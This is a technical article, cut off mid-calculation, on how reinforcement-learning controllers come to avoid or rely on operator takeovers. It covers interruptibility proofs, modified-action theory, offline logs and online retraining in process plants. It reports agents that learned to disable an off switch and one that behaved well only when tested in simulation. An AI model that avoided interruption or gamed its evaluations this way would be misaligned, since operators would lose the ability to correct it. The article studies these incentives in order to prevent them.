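$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,u) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(x',u'_{\mathrm{exec}})\right]$$

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense and that Sarsa is not, even in the weak sense. The proof for Sarsa uses an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action $b$ earns 0.9 and stays there, while action $a$ earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, $a$ earns 1 again, but an interruption forces $b$, which earns nothing. Without interruptions, always choosing $a$ is best and has a value of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

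Now suppose that interruptions happen on at least half of the visits to state 2. Even if no interruption ever followed the first visit, the value of choosing $a$ would be at most

$$1 + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0) + \frac{0.25}{1-0.5} = 1.75$$

Staying in state 1 has a value of 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Sarsa therefore settles in state 1, where nobody interrupts it, and remains 0.2 below the optimum however long it trains. In this example, avoidance reduces reward by only 0.1 per step. A process controller often has an alternative that gives up similarly little reward, such as a feed rate a few percent lower, so a moderate takeover rate could be enough to make avoidance the higher-valued choice.

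Safe Sarsa fixes this problem with a small change to Sarsa. When it updates its estimate, it draws the next action from its own uninterrupted policy, regardless of what the operator did. In the shift example, that action is to hold, so its estimate for the aggressive start is 110 once it has stopped exploring. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible under the same conditions as Q-learning.

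### What the proofs assume

The proofs apply when the number of states and actions is finite, rewards are bounded, and every state is reachable from every other. The learning rate must also shrink at a suitable speed. The learner must try every action in every state an unlimited number of times, which is the hardest condition to meet.

Takeovers work against this condition. If operators made the controller back down in every aggressive shift, the records would contain no shift in which it held. The estimate for holding would stay at its initial value, and Q-learning could not learn the 110. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem by making interruptions random and increasing their probability slowly, for example with $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$ while random exploration declines as $c/\log t$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. That schedule matters mainly for online training, since an offline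 learner has only finite data.

The choice of inputs can also break the condition. Suppose the engineer adds the mode tag to the plant state in the shift example. The halfway point becomes two states, one in automatic and one in manual, and backing down is the only action ever executed in manual. If the estimate for holding in manual starts low, Q-learning values the automatic state at 110 and the manual state at 80. The aggressive start is then worth 98 again, even though the record still stores executed actions. The proofs avoid this problem because $\theta_t$ is below 1 early on, so the learner sometimes overrides the button and observes the result, which a real mode switch never allows.

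The proofs still hold when operators' habits differ, for example if a night crew takes over more readily. Orseau and Armstrong note that interruptions may depend on the past, because they influence the policy and not the environment. But the plant's response to a given action in a given state must not change. If operators take over because they know that a fan is failing, and the state does not include the fan's condition, the plant responds differently during the hours with takeovers and the guarantee no longer applies.

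Plants with several learning controllers need a stronger condition. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) proves that Q-learning loses its protection when several learners share an environment and each observes only its own actions. In the proof, two learners each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match. If interruptions push one towards 0 and the other towards 1, each learner's chance of a reward depends on how often the other is interrupted. Similarly, on a column with separate learners for feed and reflux, a takeover of the reflux would appear in the feed learner's data as a change in the column.

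El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that two remedies work under their assumptions. In the first, each controller learns the value of the joint action, which in a plant means it needs access to the executed outputs of all the others. In the second, every controller receives a signal when anyone interrupts any of them, and leaves those steps out of its training. The proof covers leaving steps out only when the interruptions carry no information about what the plant will do next, and deleting records can introduce its own biases.

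Orseau and Armstrong's theory also excludes scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly stop at 2 a.m., for which a good learner ought to prepare. They did not know whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, could easily be made safely interruptible. This matters for process control because widely used methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjust the policy directly, although they also estimate values.

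### The modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the standard decision process, which has states, actions, rewards and rules for how the state changes. They define a modified-action decision process by adding a function $P_A(u \mid \pi, x)$, the probability that the environment receives action $u$ in state $x$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. The modification can be an operator's takeover, a safety constraint, a worn actuator or random noise, and it can depend on the whole policy. *Discovering Agents* (2022) draws the same process as a causal graph. In the graph, the learner's decision affects the next state only through the possibly overridden action, and the decision cannot depend on the result of the override.

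In an ordinary decision process, the usual objectives of reinforcement learning all lead to the same optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that these objectives lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

| Objective | Typical algorithm | Next action it assumes | Value of an aggressive start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | None, since it compares the total rewards of whole policies | 98 |
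| Bellman optimality | Q-learning on executed actions | The best one available | 110 |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | The learner's own choice | 110 |
| Empirical policy value | Sarsa (which they call Empirical Sarsa) | The executed one | 98 |

Virtual Sarsa is essentially Safe Sarsa applied to this wider class of modifications. Langlois and Everitt prove that Virtual Sarsa and Q-learning both converge to the policy that would be optimal if nobody modified the actions, again assuming unlimited visits to every state and action. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, and the paper gives an example where they have no solution.

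The objectives also differ in the kinds of avoidance they encourage. Langlois and Everitt say a learner has an adversarial state incentive if it gains by moving to states where modifications restrict it less. In a plant, this corresponds to takeover avoidance. A learner has an adversarial policy incentive if it gains by changing its immediate choices, or the policy itself, to avoid triggering the modification. Reward maximisation can create both incentives, empirical policy value can create only the state incentive, and the other two objectives create neither.

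For example, suppose a controller can propose opening a valve by 10 percent, which earns a reward of 10 if the plant receives the move, or by 5 percent, which earns 8. Operators see the proposals on a screen and cancel half of the 10 percent moves, and the reward is 4 when they cancel. Proposing 10 percent therefore earns 7 on average, so an evolution strategy proposes 5 percent. Empirical Sarsa learns only from moves that the plant received, so it credits the 10 percent move with the full 10 and keeps proposing it. However, it values the state at 7 and steers away if a neighbouring state is worth 7.5. Q-learning on executed actions also proposes 10 percent, but it values the state at 10 and does not steer away.

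Q-learning on proposed actions behaves like the evolution strategy here and switches to 5 percent moves. The smaller moves may just be gentler control, or they may be a way to make the same 10 percent move in two steps without anyone cancelling it.

### Why on-policy and off-policy do not explain the difference

In the shift example, the off-policy method ignored takeovers and the on-policy method avoided them, as long as both learned from executed actions. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) attributed their experimental results to this difference between on-policy and off-policy methods. Langlois and Everitt reject the explanation because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. Evolution strategies and Empirical Sarsa are also both on-policy, but they respond to modifications differently. Q-learning on proposed actions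 is another counterexample, since it is off-policy and avoids takeovers. An algorithm's response depends on the objective that it satisfies in the long run, and for methods that learn values, this objective depends on which next action the update assumes.

Leike and colleagues also tested Rainbow, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, and found that it ignored interruptions, as the theory predicts. This result depended on updating Rainbow with the action that was executed, which matters for anyone adapting standard software because Leike and colleagues had to make a small change to their code to do it.

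The other detail is that Leike and colleagues turned off Rainbow's multi-step returns, which add up the rewards from several steps before using the learner's own estimate of what comes next. They did this because, with three-step returns, the learner picked up partly on-policy behaviour and quickly began to avoid a state that reduced its control over its later actions. On a column with five-minute steps, a three-step return would include up to 15 minutes of the operators' actions. An engineer who chose an off-policy method to ignore takeovers could bring avoidance back by using multi-step returns.

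### The Off-Switch and Whisky-Gold experiments

Leike and colleagues designed two small grid environments that test opposite sides of the problem. In Off-Switch, the learner earns 50 points for walking down a corridor to a goal and loses 1 point for every step. One cell in the corridor interrupts the learner half the time and holds it there until the episode ends. The learner can take a longer route over a button that disables the interruption. The interruption represents legitimate supervision, so the learner should not press the button. A2C, an on-policy method that learns a policy and a value estimate together, learned to press it.

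In Whisky-Gold, the goal is again worth 50 points, and a flask of whisky on the direct route is worth 5. After drinking it, the learner moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the goal. Here the modification damages the learner's control, so the learner should walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on both environments, with 15 training runs each. They shrank the Whisky-Gold grid to four cells by two and biased the random moves away from the goal, because random moves do little harm on such a small grid. They also added a cell to Off-Switch so that interruptions would depend only on the current state.

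| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Each algorithm behaves correctly in only one of the two environments. Learners that ignore interruptions also ignore damage to their own control, and those that account for the damage also avoid interruptions. Virtual Sarsa was somewhat unstable in Off-Switch, where individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed. In another toy environment, a supervisor tests the policy in simulation before letting it act. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and badly outside it.

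These results match the theory closely, but the environments have a handful of states and the learners had millions of steps to explore them. A process controller also has no button to press. Its closest equivalent is the longer route, such as a lower feed rate.

Langlois and Everitt point out that the same algorithm can behave correctly in both environments if the designer chooses how to record each modification. If the record for Whisky-Gold holds the action from before the modification, the random stumbling becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This works only when the modification depends solely on the current state and the action chosen there.

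### Choosing what to store

A faulty actuator, such as the reflux valve that sticks at 80 percent, is the plant equivalent of the whisky. If the controller commands 85 percent and the record stores the valve's actual position as the action, the learner attributes the result to 80 percent and never learns that commanding 85 percent does not work. Its plans could then rely on a full opening that the valve cannot reach.

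The experiments suggest separating the two cases by recording the command that left the control system, whether the controller or an operator issued it, and treating everything after that point as plant behaviour.

| Event | Controller proposes | Command sent | Valve position | Action to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator takes over | 85% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Valve sticks | 85% | 85% | 80% | 85% |

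This rule is inferred from toy environments, and there appears to be no published test of it in a plant. But it is practical, because the historian's output tag normally holds the command already. For a supervisory controller, the equivalent of the command is the setpoint that the regulatory loop received. The rule fails if someone moves a valve by hand in the field, because the output tag will not show the change.

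Research on safety filters, which automatically replace a learner's unsafe actions, has led to similar advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the value estimate on executed actions, because otherwise the estimate would attribute outcomes to actions that were never applied. Robotics researchers now do much the same with human corrections. *BEE* (2026) stores the person's correction as the executed action, and *OHP-RL* (2026) also keeps the rejected proposal as an example of what the person did not want.

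Storing proposals also makes it easier for a controller to rely on takeovers. In a variant of the shift example, holding course floods the column and yields 20, while backing down in time yields 104. Operators force the controller to back down in 98 percent of shifts when it proposes to hold. If the record stores proposals, the average yield for holding is 0.98 × 104 + 0.02 × 20 = 102.3. This is more than a cautious shift yields and only 1.7 less than the yield for proposing to back down, and ordinary variation between shifts could easily hide that difference. If the record stores executed actions, the average yield is 20 for holding and 104 for backing down, so the data clearly favour backing down without a takeover.

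Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call the underlying problem action aliasing. When a filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, they all lead to the same result, so the value estimate does not distinguish between them. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) adds that the learner may then overvalue unsafe proposals whose consequences the filter corrected, so its method trains the policy on the executed actions instead. Operators are less consistent than a filter, so the results of different proposals will usually still differ somewhat in plant data, but the difference shrinks as operators get better at rescuing the plant.

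Even when the record stores executed actions, takeovers can still affect the values that some algorithms, such as Sarsa, learn. In a related result, Markgraf and colleagues prove that a learner that treats a filter as part of the environment has the same optimal values as one that treats it as part of the policy, provided the second learner also applies the filter to the next action in its update. The engineer therefore has to check both which action the record pairs with the outcome and which next action the algorithm uses in its update.

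According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), many on-policy methods have to store the proposed action, while off-policy methods can store either the proposed or the executed one. PPO, for instance, compares how likely the old and new policies are to choose a given action, and an operator's action came from neither. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) adapted PPO to work around this for simulated drones. While a supervisor is in control, their version keeps training its value estimate on what happened but gives the policy no credit or blame for proposals that nobody executed.

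This removes a source of error but probably not the incentive to avoid takeovers. The value estimate still includes the rewards earned during overrides, so states that often lead to a low-reward override will have lower values, and the policy will learn to avoid them. A2C estimates the value of states in a similar way, which fits its behaviour in Off-Switch.

Conrad and colleagues mainly studied what happens after handback. Their drones use a memory of recent observations, and after an override that memory included observations that the drones' own actions had not produced. This made collisions more likely after the drones regained control. Three redesigned networks receive the drone's last proposed action and a flag showing whether a supervisor overrode it. The best of them reduced these collisions by 74 percent compared with a standard network. A process controller with memory might need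 a similar flag, but the flag would also let it assign a separate value to manual operation, as the mode tag did in the shift example.

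## Training offline on historical data

The proof that interruptions don't affect what Q-learning eventually learns assumes that the learner can try every action in every state without limit. An offline learner has only a fixed log. If operators always take over in some plant state, the log contains no data on what the controller would have achieved there, and training longer on the same log doesn't add any.

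### Actions missing from the log

In the shift example, a cautious shift yields 100, while an aggressive one yields 110 if the controller holds its course and 80 if it backs down. If operators had taken over in every aggressive shift, a lookup table would keep its starting value for holding, while a neural network would extrapolate a value from other states and actions. Durkin and colleagues point out that taking the maximum over such extrapolations produces gross overestimates, which the learned policy then exploits. The controller may therefore choose aggressive shifts based on an estimate unrelated to how the column behaves.

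The general name for this problem is poor coverage. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the standard measure of it, which in simplified form is

$$C^* = \max_{x,u} \frac{d^{*}(x,u)}{d^{\beta}(x,u)}$$

Here $d^{*}(x,u)$ is the share of time the best policy would spend taking action $u$ in state $x$, and $d^{\beta}(x,u)$ is the share of the log with that action in that state. If the best policy would hold its course at high pressure 10 percent of the time, and this makes up 0.1 percent of the log, the ratio is 100. The amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C^*$. If operators always took over at high pressure, the ratio is infinite, and no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the behaviour policy.

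An older controller that always does the same thing causes a similar gap. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials in which DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, trained a controller for the chillers, cooling towers and pumps at two large sites. The historical data came from a controller that followed fixed rules, so many settings never changed. A network trained on this data to predict energy use often based its predictions on the weather and other measurements, and not on the settings. Its prediction error was low, but it was useless for choosing settings. A plant log with long stretches of constant manual output could well have the same effect.

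Offline methods fill these gaps in different ways. The table shows the value each type of method would give an aggressive start in the shift example if the log stores executed actions. A cautious start is worth 100. The figures are calculated for an invented column, and no study appears to have measured them in a plant.

| Method | Takeovers in 40% of aggressive shifts | Takeovers in all aggressive shifts |
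|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None, copies the mixture of holding and backing down | None, always backs down |
| One-step or Monte Carlo values | 98 | 80 |
| Implicit Q-learning, a pessimistic method, at a typical setting | 103 | 80 |
| Learned plant model | 110 | Depends on extrapolation |

### Imitation

The simplest offline method is behaviour cloning, which trains the controller to reproduce the logged action in each state and ignores the reward. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, recommend always including it as a baseline. On their simulated polymerisation reactor, the offline controllers they tried, including one trained by behaviour cloning, had trouble close to the setpoint and tended to settle slightly away from it.

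A controller trained by behavior cloning assigns no values to states, so it has no incentive to avoid takeovers or to rely on them. It copies whatever the log stores as the action. If the log stores executed actions, the clone copies the operators' corrections as well as the old controller's moves, and makes those corrections itself where operators used to step in. That may reduce takeovers, but the clone still reaches the states where they happened. If the log stores the old controller's proposed actions, the clone also copies the ones that operators overrode, and operators have to take over as often as before.

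Training on actions from two sources can also produce an action that neither source would have taken. Suppose the old controller held a valve at 80 percent open, and operators cut it to 50 percent in 40 percent of cases. A clone trained to minimise squared error learns the average, 68 percent. This may be a reasonable compromise for a steam valve, but it could also leave the valve too open to prevent flooding and too closed to be profitable.

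### Estimating the value of past behaviour

One-step methods use the reward, but only to evaluate what happened in the past. They estimate how well things went after each logged action, and the controller then picks the action with the best estimate. The usual estimate is a Monte Carlo one, which adds up the discounted rewards that followed. For step $k$ of a run with $H$ steps, it is

$$G_k = \sum_{j=0}^{H-1-k} \gamma^j r_{k+j}$$

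A regression model then learns to predict $G_k$ from the state and action. As Chan and colleagues explain, this prediction estimates the value of taking an action once and then following the historical operating practice. If that practice included takeovers, $G_k$ includes the rewards earned while operators were in charge. The method therefore resembles Sarsa, which also estimates the value of the behaviour that actually followed. A controller trained this way should learn to avoid takeovers where they reduced the reward and to rely on them where they rescued the plant.

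In the shift example, a one-step method values an aggressive start at 98, as Sarsa does, so the controller starts cautiously. Halfway through an aggressive shift, however, the same controller would hold its course, because holding earned more than backing down in the log. Its later choices would make an aggressive start worth 110, but the estimate is calculated as if operators will interrupt as often as they used to.

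Chan and colleagues note that further improvement would require evaluating the new policy and repeating the process. In the example, a second round would raise the estimate to 110 and remove the avoidance. However, the method would then have to base estimates on other estimates, which brings back the risk of extrapolation error. A second round would not help if operators had always taken over, because the log would contain no record of holding.

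*HOFLON*, the method that Durkin and colleagues developed for start-ups and grade changes, is a one-step method of this kind. It has a set of decision trees that predicts $G_k$, and an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the logged combinations of state and action. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar combinations badly, so its error $\phi$ indicates how far a proposed action is from anything in the log. At each step, a numerical search chooses the action that maximises

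$$\hat{Q}(x,u) - \lambda_1\,\phi(x,u) - \lambda_2\,\lVert u - u_{\text{previous}} \rVert^2$$

The last term penalizes sudden moves, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two penalties. The search took about a quarter of a second on a laptop, while the simulated reactor needed a new action only every 30 minutes.

Durkin and colleagues tested *HOFLON* on two simulated processes. In the polymerisation reactor, the controller had to bring the polymer concentration up to its target while holding the temperature near 350 K, with a risk of thermal runaway. *HOFLON* earned an average total reward of 13,044, compared with 10,583 for implicit Q-learning and 10,135 for the conventional controllers that had produced the data. In the paper machine, the controller had to change from a light grade to a heavier one with more ash. *HOFLON* again earned the highest reward. It controlled ash and moisture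 better than the other two controllers, but the paper's weight slightly worse.

Chan and colleagues tested how much this success depended on staying close to the data. Without the autoencoder, 4 of 15 reactor start-ups failed. They then replaced the trees and the autoencoder with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard deviation grows with distance from the data. The new controller maximises $\mu - \kappa\sigma$, with the same penalty on sudden moves. With $\kappa = 3$, none of 15 start-ups failed. The median reward was about the same as *HOFLON*'s (13,464 against 13,393), and the worst run was better (13,398 against 12,411).

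With $\kappa = 0$, which removes the allowance for uncertainty, 13 of the 15 start-ups failed. In the logged runs, the coolant had stayed between 340 and 345 K. Far from its data, a Gaussian process predicts roughly the average return, so an untried coolant temperature looked acceptable. The controller set the coolant to its upper limit of 400 K, and the reactor ran away to more than 550 K.

No operator took over in any of these simulated runs, so we can only infer what the two methods would learn from takeovers. The uncertainty term probably wouldn't correct for them. Chan and colleagues define $\sigma$ as uncertainty about the average return, which excludes the variation between individual runs. If operators took over hundreds of times at high pressure, the log would contain plenty of high-pressure data, so $\sigma$ would be small there even though the controller's estimate of the average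 return included the effect of the takeovers.

The discount factor limits how far ahead a takeover can affect the controller's choices. Both studies used $\gamma = 0.9$ with 30-minute steps, so a reward five hours ahead counts for 35 percent of its full value and a reward one day ahead for less than 1 percent. A takeover later in the same shift would therefore affect the controller's choices, but one the next day would hardly do so.

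### Manual switch-offs in the cooling trials

The cooling trials also used Monte Carlo estimates, but with a much shorter horizon. Every five minutes, the controller chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. For each candidate, it predicted the average power use over the next 15 minutes. It used about 9 percent less energy than Trane's rule-based controller at a university and about 13 percent less at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site.

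A takeover in these trials normally meant returning control to the rules. According to Luo and colleagues, this happened automatically if the learned controller exceeded an operating limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permissible action. DeepMind and Trane could also switch the controller off by hand if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. Trane then had to flip a switch before it could resume.

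The researchers calculated the savings without the two hours after every change of controller, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. For training, they eventually used only data from periods when the learned controller was in charge, even though the rules had produced about ten times as much data. This gave the network more varied settings to learn from and removed the fallback periods. The researchers do not say what they did with the last 15 minutes before a switch-off, when part of the measured energy use came from the rules.

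Even if those minutes stayed in the data, the incentive to avoid switch-offs was probably weak. A switch-off could affect the estimates for only the three preceding steps, even if a less efficient controller then ran for a whole day. This protection comes from the short horizon, and many processes need a longer one. In the trials, deciding how many chillers to run required looking two hours ahead, so the researchers used a separate set of rules for those decisions.

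The controller did learn to avoid one cause of switch-offs. It discarded any candidate action that would probably break an operating limit within 15 minutes. This counts as hazard avoidance when the limit reflects a real need of the building. But the limits were sometimes so tight that both controllers broke them, and in those cases the filter would have kept the controller out of harmless states.

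### Pessimistic Q-learning

Pessimistic methods keep Q-learning's assumption that a good action comes next, but lower the value of actions that are rare in the log. In its basic form, the adjustment is

$$\tilde{Q}(x,u) = \hat{Q}(x,u) - \Gamma(x,u)$$

where the penalty $\Gamma$ shrinks as the number of examples grows, typically with its square root.

Rawat compares several offline methods in a simulation of a shop that prices perishable stock. Fitted Q-iteration, which has no pessimism penalty, earned 25 percent of the best possible return. Three pessimistic methods earned about 92 percent. Behaviour cloning earned 97 percent, because the historical prices were already close to the best ones. The actions recorded at a plant with experienced operators may also be close to the best ones, and if a pessimistic method does not outperform behaviour cloning there, training on rewards has brought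 no benefit.

In another of Rawat's examples, an engine has either low or high mileage, and its owner can keep it or replace it. The log contains 40 records of each combination except replacing at high mileage, which never appears. Replacing is the best choice at high mileage, with a true value of 4.31. Conservative Q-learning, which pushes down the values of rare actions, valued replacement at −2.78 (the exact figure depends on a technical setting) and keeping the engine at 2.00, so the learner would keep a worn engine indefinitely.

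By the same reasoning, if operators always made the controller back down, a pessimistic learner would give holding a low value and an aggressive start a value of about 80, so it would choose caution. That choice is defensible when nobody knows whether holding would have earned 110 or flooded the column. If the column was sound, though, the choice is takeover avoidance and loses 10 units per shift.

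Between occasional and universal takeovers, the outcome depends on settings that engineers usually choose for other reasons. Implicit Q-learning estimates the value of a state from the logged actions only, giving more weight to the better ones. A parameter $\tau$ sets how much more. In the shift example, with takeovers in 40 percent of aggressive shifts, the value $V$ of the halfway point satisfies

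$$\tau \times 0.6 \times (110 - V) = (1-\tau) \times 0.4 \times (V - 80)$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the solution is 98, the same as for Sarsa. It rises to 103 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 108 at $\tau = 0.9$, and approaches Q-learning's 110 as $\tau$ approaches 1. The controller chooses aggressive shifts only if $\tau$ is above 0.57. If operators had taken over in 90 percent of aggressive shifts, this threshold would be 0.95. The typical setting of $\tau = 0.7$ would then give a value of 86, and the controller would avoid aggressive shifts.

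Batch-constrained Q-learning switches more abruptly. It excludes any action whose frequency, relative to the most common action in the same state, is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it excludes holding once operators take over in more than 77 percent of aggressive shifts. The value of an aggressive start then falls from 110 to 80 in one step. A small change in operators' habits between two years of data could reverse what the controller learns.

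### Learned plant models and hidden causes

An engineer can also use the log to fit a model that predicts the next plant state from the current state and action, and then train the controller inside that model. If the logged actions include every move the operators made, the model describes only the plant, so a controller trained in it has no takeovers to avoid or rely on. If the log stores the actions the controller proposed rather than those applied, or omits a valve that only operators use, the operators' usual response becomes part of the model, and the controller can again learn to avoid takeovers or rely on them.

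A model can also be wrong because of something the log omits, such as the failing condenser fan that operators had heard about. Rawat's engine example gives an idea of the size of the error. In this version, a hidden grade changes from one period to the next. In periods of good grade, an engine that the owner keeps has a 30 percent chance of wearing out, and in periods of bad grade a 70 percent chance. The two are equally common, so the true average is 50 percent. But the owner in the log kept the engine in 75 percent of bad periods and only 25 percent of good ones. Bad periods therefore make up three quarters of the records of keeping, and the apparent chance of wearing out is

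$$0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.6$$

This lowers the estimated value of a low-mileage engine from 5.34 to 4.74. More data of the same kind would only narrow the uncertainty around the wrong value.

Operators probably create the opposite error, as in the shifts when they stepped in to prevent flooding, which left the log with examples of holding only where it went well. If the owner's habits are reversed in Rawat's formula, the apparent chance of wearing out is 40 percent and the value is 6.03. A learner that ignores takeovers would be most exposed to this kind of error because it acts on the value of holding.

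If someone recorded the hidden cause $z$, the engineer can correct the model by averaging over how common each cause is in a given state, whatever the operator did:

$$P(x' \mid x, \mathrm{do}(u)) = \sum_z P(x' \mid x,u,z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(u)$ means that the controller takes the action regardless of $z$. In Rawat's simulations, this correction reduced the error in the value from 0.60 to 0.01. For the condenser fan, the engineer would add the fan's condition to the log and weight the outcomes by how often the fan was failing, which was 25 percent of high-pressure hours. The correction still requires some hours when the fan was failing and nobody took over. If nobody recorded the cause, the engineer can at best calculate a range for the value. Rawat notes that this range widens exponentially with the number of steps if the hidden cause can affect every decision.

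### Deleting the shifts with takeovers

Deleting every shift in which operators took over, to keep their behaviour out of the training data, can make matters worse, as another invented example shows. A cautious shift again yields 100. An aggressive shift yields 120 with good feed, which arrives 60 percent of the time. With bad feed, it would yield only 60 without intervention, but operators always open a bypass valve that the controller cannot operate, and the shift yields 90.

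| How the engineer treats takeovers | Calculation | Value of an aggressive shift |
|---|---|---|
| True value without operators | 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 60 | 96 |
| Keep the rescued shifts | 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 90 | 108 |
| Delete the rescued shifts | 120 | 120 |

Without operator intervention, the cautious shift is better. Both common treatments make the aggressive shift look better, and deletion overstates its value the most. Storing executed actions does not help, because the controller's own action is the same whether or not an operator opens the bypass. A pessimism penalty does not help either, because it depends on how much data there is, and the log contains many aggressive shifts. The penalty does not correct for the removal of bad outcomes.

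Deletion causes this bias because it changes how often each outcome appears to follow an action. After deletion, aggressive shifts seem never to have bad feed. The learner therefore learns to choose the action that leads to takeovers, which will make them more frequent, and even unlimited data would not correct the error.

The bias can arise even when operators rescue only some of the bad-feed shifts. If they rescued half, the remaining log would contain three good-feed shifts for every bad one, with an average yield of (3 × 120 + 60) / 4 = 105, still above 100. In this example, deleting the rescued shifts leads to the wrong choice once operators rescue more than a quarter of the bad-feed shifts.

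If the log records feed quality, the engineer can correct the average to 96 by counting each surviving bad-feed shift twice, to stand in for the one that was deleted. Otherwise, every surviving shift gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 105. Reweighting is also impossible if operators always step in when the feed is bad, because no bad-feed shifts remain.

If the rescued shifts are kept in the training data, the forecast is accurate as long as operators behave as before. Aggressive shifts earn the plant 108 on average when rescues are reliable, and at least 100 as long as operators rescue a third of the bad-feed shifts. But the controller then depends on the operators, and the forecast leaves out both their workload and what happens on a night when the control room is busy with another problem.

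To find the value without operators, the engineer needs the yield of a bad-feed shift in which nobody steps in, but the log does not contain it. The cautious shift is better if that yield is below 70, since 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 70 = 100. A rough heat and mass balance, or a process engineer's memory of an old incident, may be enough to tell whether the yield is below 70.

### Where an episode ends

A less visible choice is how to mark the point where a takeover begins. Training software usually expects data in episodes, and each logged step has a flag $d$ that is 1 at the end of an episode and 0 otherwise. The learner updates its estimate towards

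$$r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,V(x')$$

When the terminal flag is 1, the learner sets the value of everything after that step to zero. This is correct at the end of a game but wrong at an operator takeover, because the plant keeps running.

Suppose a column earns a reward of 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.99. If it runs indefinitely, its value is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If an operator takes over after 10 steps and the engineer marks this as the end of an episode, the value becomes

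$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^9 \approx 9.6$$

The takeover now looks as if it had destroyed the plant, so the learner has a strong incentive to avoid takeovers. This would happen with Q-learning too, even though the log stores executed actions.

Negative rewards reverse the effect. If the learner receives a reward of −1 per step, the value is −100 when the column keeps running and −9.6 when a takeover ends the episode. The learner would then seek takeovers, because they appear to stop the negative rewards. Minimising energy use, as Luo and colleagues did, produces a negative reward at every step. Their 15-minute targets avoid the problem because they measure average power, which does not shrink when the period is shorter.

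Monte Carlo estimates have the same weakness even without a flag. Chan and colleagues mention that they sum rewards only to the end of each run. At their discount factor of 0.9, a column that receives a reward of 1 at every step should have a return of 10, but the computed return is only 6.5 when 10 steps remain in the record and 1 at the last step. Their runs last 200 steps, so this affects a small part of the data. If an engineer cut a plant log at every takeover, it would affect the steps just before operators intervened, and the estimates would be much too low for states in which takeovers are common.

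The alternative is to cut the record at the takeover while still estimating the later value. The engineer leaves out everything that happened while the operator was in charge, but sets $d = 0$ at the cut, so the learner adds its own estimate of what the state is worth. For a Monte Carlo estimate with $n$ steps before the takeover, the target becomes

$$G = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \gamma^j r_j + \gamma^n V(x_n)$$

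In the example, the first 10 steps contribute 9.6 and the remaining value contributes 0.99¹⁰ × 100 = 90.4, which restores the total of 100. The state $x_n$ should be the last one before the operator acted.

The learner has to estimate $V(x_n)$ from other visits to similar states in which the controller stayed in charge. If those visits were mostly the harmless ones, the estimate will be too high, as in the bypass example. If there were no such visits, the learner has to extrapolate, and the result depends on how it handles missing data.

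*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, pessimistic learners favour policies that keep them within the states covered by the data over the long term. Its discussion includes logs that stop early because someone intervened for safety. A clone may copy the actions that led up to the cut and end up in states with no data, while a pessimistic learner tends to turn away earlier. Cutting the log at takeovers may therefore not make a pessimistic controller indifferent to them. If every logged visit to a state ended in a takeover, the controller will probably avoid that state, whether or not it is dangerous.

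## Training online and retraining on a running plant

An online learner collects its own data, so an operator takeover can affect both its current estimates and the data it collects later. When operators take over in a state, the next update either lowers that state's estimated value or leaves it unchanged, depending on the algorithm. If the estimate falls, the controller enters the state less often and collects less new data about it.

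### How avoidance sustains itself

Suppose operators in the shift example now take over in only 20 percent of aggressive shifts. An aggressive shift then yields an average of 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 80 = 104, compared with 100 for a cautious one, so even a learner that counts takeovers in full should favor aggressive shifts.

Let an on-policy learner start with the correct estimate of 104 and a learning rate of 0.2. If operators happen to take over in its first aggressive shift, the new estimate is

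$$0.8 \times 104 + 0.2 \times 80 = 99.2$$

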